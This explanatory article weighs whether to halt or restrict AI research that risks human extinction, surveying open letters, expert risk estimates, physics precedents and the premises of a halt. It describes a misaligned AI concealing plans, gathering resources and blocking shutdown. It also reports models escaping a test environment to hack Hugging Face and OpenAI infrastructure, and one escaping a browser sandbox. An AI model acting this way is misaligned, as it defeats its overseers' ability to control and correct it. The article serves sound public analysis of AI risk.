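# Whether to Restrict or Halt AI Research That Carries a Risk of Human Extinction

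## The question and how it came to be asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Several leaders of the field, including the chief executives of three major AI companies, have signed a public warning that it carries a risk of human extinction. If research might kill everyone, should the people doing it make it safer or stop?

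Societies usually handle dangerous technology by making it safer. Engineers, for example, kept building aircraft while they learned why aircraft crash. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, so people who want to stop AI research that carries this risk argue that the safety work has to succeed before the dangerous system exists. People who want to continue reply that stopping has its own dangers, because it gives up whatever AI would have done for medicine and science and may leave someone less careful to build the system.

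Extinction risk here means the probability that an event kills every human being. A risk is non-negligible if it is large enough that people must consider it when making a decision, and they disagree about how large it must be.

### Frontier models and the loss of control

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In March 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4, which later models have long since overtaken.

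A model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers don't program its abilities by hand; it acquires them through training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on tasks, such as writing working programs, and reinforce whatever succeeds.

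Capability grows with compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Prediction error falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, with each tenfold increase cutting the error that training can still remove by roughly the same fraction. Lower error has tended to bring new abilities, which developers often discover only by testing. Better algorithms also raise capability, because they get the same result from less compute. Halving the compute needed helps a laboratory about as much as doubling its chips.

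In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Some of that code goes into the next models. Recursive self-improvement is the stage at which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help, each generation speeding up the next. Some AI executives put it three to five years away, according to BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). But in an essay that Lockwood excerpts in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors.

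The feared route to extinction starts with AI that improves itself. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. If capabilities research advances faster than safety research, self-improvement could produce superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks, before anyone can align it reliably. Training reinforces behaviour that looks right to the trainers, so a system might end up with aims that match theirs in every test but diverge elsewhere. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the system would have reason to gather resources, conceal its plans and block a shutdown. People would then face an opponent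 that plans better than they do. Even without hating them, it might kill them because they are in the way, or take over the land and energy they need to live. All of this is conjecture about systems that do not yet exist, and critics dispute every step.

### What a rule can stop

Newspapers and politicians use the words for the options loosely, and much of the disagreement turns on them, so they need fixed meanings.

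| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | Any binding limit on AI research or development, from licensing to a ban | A law under which a company needs a licence to train a model above a set amount of compute |
| Halt | A stop to a defined class of AI research or development, temporary or open-ended | A company stops training larger models until further notice |
| Pause | A halt with a fixed length or a stated condition for ending it | Six months in which nobody trains a model more powerful than GPT-4 |
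| Ban | A legal prohibition with no planned end | A permanent prohibition on building superintelligence |
| Pacing | Deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it | Developers leave more time between major advances so that testers can keep up |
| Safety regulation | Rules that let development continue if the developer passes tests or audits, or has safeguards in place | A company may release a model once outside testers have checked that it will not help to make a biological weapon |

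People often confuse pacing AI development with pausing it. When Amodei urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, BNN Bloomberg carried a report that described this as a call for "a pause in the technology's development". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported more accurately that Amodei wanted more time between major advances and did not ask researchers to stop. Companies that pace themselves may still reach superintelligence, but later.

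Safety regulation is the main alternative to a halt, but it can have the same effect. If no developer can pass a required test, development stops just as it would under a ban.

It also matters which activity a rule covers. Research produces knowledge, such as a training method that needs less compute. Development turns that knowledge into a particular system, chiefly by training it. Deployment puts the system to use, whether for customers or inside the company. A rule can stop one of these without stopping the others. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outran its guardrails, as quoted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The "and/or" matters because a company that only delays deployment can go on training. Sanders, a US senator, has also proposed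 a limit on hardware. The draft in Sanders (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Researchers could still work with existing machines.

A rule that covers only deployment may come too late to prevent extinction. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. A condition on public release would not have prevented that. A cap on training compute applies earlier, but researchers could still look for algorithms that get more out of the compute allowed. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict research itself, as the earliest well-known proposal for a halt aimed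 to do.

### From relinquishment to prohibition

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. He argued that the products of these technologies could copy themselves, so the effects of an accident or attack would spread. He thought the technologies would require only knowledge that small groups could obtain, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

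Joy's discussion of intelligent machines drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had written that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space until humans cannot afford the necessities of life. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for such machines by about 2030.

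Joy then considered ways to live with the danger. Moving into space would abandon most of humanity and might bring the danger along. A defensive shield, such as a swarm of protective nanomachines, could itself attack the living world. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The model was biological weapons, which the United States had abandoned unilaterally, reasoning that they took great effort to create and would then be easy to copy.

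Joy admitted that verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would be hard. Forbidden work is harder to detect the more it resembles legitimate work, and these technologies were thoroughly commercial. Joy foresaw inspection on an unprecedented scale, with a real loss of privacy, and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and blow the whistle on violations. AI has so far differed from the essay's picture in one way, because training a frontier model has taken huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier for inspectors to find than ideas are.

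The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He held that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He and Joy had set out the choice between stopping the research and making it safer in nearly the same form as today. No government adopted relinquishment for AI. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky kept warning a fairly small audience about self-improving machines.

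The question reached a wider audience after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter stressed that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It did not say what should happen if nobody had met the safety standard after six months.

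Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that pranksters or opponents had added some of the early names without those people's consent.

Yudkowsky objected that the halt should be indefinite, because alignment might take decades. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, had called a pause unrealistic and a help to bad actors, according to Fortune (2023), and it circulated its own letter that July. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals who meet international standards. The laboratories did not pause. Companies invested heavily in larger data centres, Musk launched a competing AI company within months of signing, and OpenAI announced GPT-5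 in August 2025.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second public statement of 2023, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated aim was to open up discussion and to show experts who took the most severe risks seriously how many others did too.

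The statement's signatories were more surprising than its content. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). It also listed the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed.

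Altman had criticised the March letter, which asked for a halt without mentioning extinction, as short on technical detail about where a pause was needed. The May sentence was easier for a chief executive to sign because it named extinction but proposed no halt. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did ask for global cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. Governments began to take an interest, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, but development continued.

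The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 combined the demand for a halt with the warning of extinction. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text listed human extinction as one of several concerns, along with economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties.

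This was a demand for a pause, though possibly a very long one, because it stated conditions for lifting the prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and other headlines called it a ban. Stuart Russell, a signatory and coauthor of the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The demand went further than that, since ordinary safety regulation would let a single developer go ahead after passing a test, whereas here every developer would have to wait for scientists and the public to agree. It was narrower than the 2023 demand in that it didn't restrict models short of superintelligence.

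The signatories were more politically diverse than any earlier group. They included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the pope on AI. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists none of the three chief executives from 2023 among its notable names. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that claim, because a person may reject unregulated development and still want the United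 States to develop superintelligence first.

No government has enacted such a prohibition. On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Nine days later Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026).

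## How large the risk is thought to be, and how large is too large

Whether the danger justifies a halt depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone and on the highest probability of this that people should accept. Published estimates of the risk of extinction range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. AI researchers have argued much less about the acceptable level, but physicists had to consider it when they built the first atomic bomb, and again before they switched on large particle colliders.

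### Who has put a number on it

In early September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence endangers human lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade", in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). He also called current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), so his estimate concerns systems that companies have yet to build.

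Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure that October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving expected human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later. Irving did not claim the figure was precise. It mainly reflected Irving's belief that the most basic disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course.

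Other warnings from the same weeks are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. Someone who expects regulation could accept that figure and still think extinction unlikely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which people might survive.

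The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for research that led to today's systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%, so LeCun's is at least a thousand times lower than the other two. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the other end, at 99.9%. The list comes from secondary sources and mixes definitions, since some people meant extinction and others a permanent loss of human power.

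People who volunteer estimates in public may be unusual, so surveys are a useful check. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, giving different groups different wordings. Those given the most general wording, which is reproduced in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. The question had no deadline. It also covered futures in which people survive but never regain control, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

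One worry about this survey is that unconcerned researchers may have quit partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that in the worst case, with the least concerned 5% dropping out and another 5% skipping a question, the medians would still be 5%. This answers the worry about people who started the survey, but not about those who ignored the invitation.

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Assuming that AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at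 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put it at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before so many people died.

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so a catastrophe of this kind could fall far short of extinction. Since a sudden extinction would also count as one, the probability an expert gives it cannot be higher than that expert's answer here, and is probably a good deal lower. Other surveys use an even lower threshold. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count. In November, *AI researchers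 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop frontier development, which people can want for reasons other than extinction.

### What kind of number this is

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down because many have, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often it causes human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no established field has a record of predicting such an event, so listeners who hear "10%" from a specialist mistake a personal impression for a measurement. Shendruk makes a similar complaint, but also shows how easily people distort these figures when repeating them, by restating Hubinger's time frame of a decade as "by 2030".

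Estimates of extinction risk express degrees of confidence. A person who gives 10% is about as confident that extinction will happen as that they would draw the one marked ball from a bag of ten. Such an estimate is meaningful but hard to test, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Decision-makers need not ignore such numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with the warnings that engineers gave, also without large statistical trials, before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Risk managers often have to derive rough, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and they have nothing better to use when continuing is itself a choice. The evidence on AI is rougher than it was for the shuttle, whose engineers had inspected damaged parts from earlier flights.

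Estimates of extinction risk are rough, and they can change greatly with how the question is asked. In work that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up, the researchers first listed some familiar probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million. People tend to write whole numbers on a percentage scale and tiny ones after seeing a list of rare events, so neither answer should be taken as what respondents really believed.

 

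Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in surveys of AI researchers, which may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

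Asking AI systems does not solve the problem. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. But the models' answers probably came from the same human estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### When experts differ by a factor of a hundred

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether long discussion would lead them to agree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed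 their minds in an earlier tournament, even though the institute paid them to persuade one another. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks, which is mild evidence for the sceptics.

The average of 20% and 0.12% depends heavily on the method used, so it should not be treated as the expert view. The ordinary mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any scale, is about 1.5%.

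A weaker but safer conclusion is that even a minister who gives the concerned group only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the sceptics, should estimate the risk at about 0.32% (0.99 × 0.12% + 0.01 × 20%). Most of that comes from the concerned group's figure. To get far below 0.1%, the minister would have to reject both groups' figures, as LeCun in effect does.

The expected number of deaths from an event is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so even a small probability of extinction means many expected deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, the sceptics' 0.12% comes to 9.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety research and calculates that cutting the probability of extinction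 by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Physicists had already disagreed about whether this multiplication makes sense.

### The bomb and the collider

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the heat of the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might fuse their neighbours, and so on around the world. Emil Konopinski and colleagues found no reasonable ground to expect this. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and recommended more work. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945.

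Their analysis gave no probability of disaster, but a famous estimate exists. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces it to an interview that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, where the number came from. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did regard three in a million as about the limit. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about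 7,000 expected deaths.

The next case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, built at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State to smash gold nuclei together. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, and physicists had speculated about "strange matter" that also contains a third. The fear was that the collider might produce a negatively charged lump of strange matter, called a strangelet, which would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think that such strangelets could not exist or that the collider could not make them.

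Two groups looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the danger, and Arnon Dar and colleagues derived another from the rate at which stars explode. Dar's main bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Busza's ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. One assumption was that collisions of iron nuclei, which are fairly common in cosmic rays, could stand in well enough for collisions of gold nuclei. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy as iron nuclei.

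Dar's group called its bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world population of the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Busza's most cautious bound, multiplied by the world's population, gave 60,000 expected deaths. Kent then asked whether the American government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and thought it obviously would not. Applying that answer to the collider requires two assumptions: that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that a gamble with lives is no better than a certain loss of the same expected size. Insurance regulators and investors make similar assumptions about money. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. Busza's group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent's criticism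 and declined to say what bound would be acceptable.

The weakness in using Kent's 120 against the collider is that it is based on an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate. The evidence showed that the risk was no higher than 2 in 100 million, and it was compatible with a risk of zero. Kent acknowledges this, and argues only that someone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the true risk is that high. Estimates for AI, such as Hubinger's 10%, are direct guesses at the risk. AI developers also lack evidence comparable to the Moon's survival, since there is no natural record of superintelligence spanning billions of years.

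### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that probability, the expected number of deaths would be negligible for any population. But the chance that a physicist is wrong is greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

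Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report gives one in a billion. Suppose also that an argument of this quality has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

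P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A lower estimate from the physics would therefore barely reduce the total, which would still be one in a million if the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰.

An error rate of one in a thousand is a reasonable assumption for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Physicists working on dangerous projects make mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Dar's argument for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3%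 chance of containing an error.

The collider's safety argument had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. People can only look back from planets that still exist, so they would find Earth intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this bias and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The gap was harmless, but nobody knew that during those five years.

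A second independent argument for safety makes a mistaken conclusion less likely, because both arguments would have to fail. The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers of argument. First, any tiny black holes the collider produced should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, if both expectations were wrong, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered this case much stronger than a single argument, but they wanted people outside physics to examine it before the collider started.

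Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reason that since there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Advocates of AI can try a similar argument by pointing to disasters that AI might prevent. It works only if those disasters are about as likely as the ones AI might cause, which has to be settled by evidence.

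For AI, the formula weakens confident claims on either side. If a developer argues that a new model has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, but the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 10%, the total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the developer's figure. If someone is 99.9% sure of doom, but their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the total falls to about 90%. An estimate in the middle, such as Hubinger's, changes much less because it already allows for error.

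### What counts as non-negligible

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for accidents that damage the core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. Neither event comes close to extinction, and core damage may kill nobody. Hubinger's 10%, if spread evenly over the decade, would be about 1% a year, a hundred times the benchmark for core damage.

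Kent derived a limit on extinction risk from a British rule for nuclear waste. The rule capped the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at one in 100,000 a year, and required operators to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. An accident causing such harm would typically kill about five people. Kent multiplied one in a million by five deaths and divided by 6 billion people, which gives an equivalent limit for extinction of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The limit is stricter for anyone who counts future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts for another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

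Proposals about AI, including the 2023 open letter and the 2025 statement, have mostly set their standards in words rather than numbers. Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control, which he calls the Compton constant, before they build superintelligence, but calculating that probability does not set a limit on how high it may be. The older standards can at least be compared with one another.

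| Standard | Extinction risk is non-negligible above | Expected deaths at that level, among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British cap on risk to one person from nuclear waste, applied to everyone | 1 in 100,000 a year | 80,000 a year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million for a single test | 24,000 |
| Natural risk of a 10 km asteroid strike | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
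| One expected death | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| British waste rule, adjusted by Kent for the number of deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²² a year | Less than a trillionth a year |

The choice among these standards matters less than their range, a factor of 10¹⁷, suggests. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 1.6 in 100,000 a year, slightly above even the loosest limit in the table. LeCun's estimate of "below 0.01%" has no lower bound, so it could fall below some or all of the limits. People who call the risk negligible therefore cannot rely on a high threshold alone and have to show that the estimates are wrong by orders of magnitude. By Ord and colleagues' formula, their own argument would have to be extremely reliable.

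*Big Bang, Low Bar* uses the same threshold to answer Pascal's mugging, the worry that anyone could block any activity by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome with a tiny probability. The probabilities that AI researchers give for human extinction are not tiny. A risk above the threshold may still be worth taking, and Kent accepts that an experiment's benefits can justify a danger, although they cannot make it negligible.

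## The argument for stopping the research instead of making it safer

The argument that developers should stop a class of AI research needs six premises, and it fails if any one of them is false. The possibility that the research might kill everyone is not enough on its own to justify a halt, though people often argue as if it were.

| | Premise | What follows if only this premise is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
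| 1 | Continuing carries a non-negligible risk of extinction | There is no danger of extinction large enough to justify stopping |
| 2 | Safety work will not bring that risk down to an acceptable level before dangerous systems exist | Developers can carry on, because the safety work will be ready in time |
| 3 | A halt would lower the total risk | A halt has costs and leaves people in as much danger as before |
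| 4 | The losses from a halt do not outweigh the reduction in risk, or nobody may impose the risk at all | People give up more than they gain, and developers were entitled to take the risk |
| 5 | No milder restriction would do as well | Governments should choose the milder restriction |
| 6 | Governments and companies can agree on a halt and keep it | A halt would be a good thing, but nobody can bring it about |

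Someone who is 80% confident of each of the six premises should be only about 26% confident of all six together (0.8⁶) if the premises are independent. They are not really independent, because a person who expects safety work to fail will probably expect mild rules to fail too, so the combined figure should be somewhat higher. A halt could be reasonable without certainty, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, but anyone who calls the case for a halt obvious is claiming to be sure of all six premises.

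Premise 1 is hard to reject, since even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is above the loosest of the older limits on extinction risk. Premises 3, 4 and 6 depend largely on hardware, medicine, ethics and international politics, while premises 2 and 5 depend on what safety work can do.

### Learning without a second try

Nobody can learn from an extinction, but developers can learn from smaller failures if those come first. One such failure happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking abilities, and that the models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company afterwards tightened its isolation, monitoring and alignment training.

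An optimist can see this as ordinary learning from mistakes, with tolerable harm. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a prohibition, disagrees and, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Which of them is right depends on whether the small failures have the same causes as the fatal one would. When a model breaks out of a test because it pursues its task too single-mindedly, developers learn about that fault. They learn much less about a system that understands its situation and behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, because such a system would have reason to avoid small failures.

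Another worry is that a safety method may work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that such a method could give developers a false sense of security. They considered the AI of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity, so they were more concerned with which safety techniques would still work later than with that AI's faults.

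A sandbox that contained one AI model gives limited assurance about the next. A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer where untrusted code can run without touching the rest. It may hold every model its designers have tried in it, then fail against one that finds flaws no human knew about. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026, can find such flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts set the model to attack a hardened web browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

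Human supervision has a similar weakness. As a model's abilities increasingly exceed those of its trainers, the trainers find it harder to tell a good answer from one that is only persuasive. Developers can use other AI systems to help check the model's work, but then they need a reason to trust those systems.

### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger also explain why an AI system might kill everyone without anyone having designed it to. They call a system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if every human being agreed to try. A prepotent system need not be superintelligent. It might do science and engineering better than all human experts together, persuade nations to hand over their resources, or copy itself faster than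 people can respond, as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal.

The human fragility argument starts from the fact that people can live only within a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and need oxygen, liquid water and complicated food. Machines can work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system changes the Earth on a global scale and nobody can stop it, and many kinds of change would, if they continued for long enough, destroy something that people need to live. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many routes. If, for illustration, the changes had a 10% chance of ruining each of ten necessary conditions, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would survive would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system would probably make the Earth unlivable if nobody had made an effort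 to keep it safe, much as a planet picked at random would probably be unlivable.

One objection is that developers don't pick AI systems at random. They train them on human writing, keep the useful ones and discard many that misbehave. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on which systems people build, and that more coordinated safety work would lower it. They add that without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, nobody can say how much risk a given system poses or how much of that risk further work would remove.

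Another objection is that farming and industry changed the world as much as a prepotent system must by definition, and people survived both. But people made those changes themselves and could correct them. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out 14 years later. By definition, people could not correct the changes made by a prepotent system in this way.

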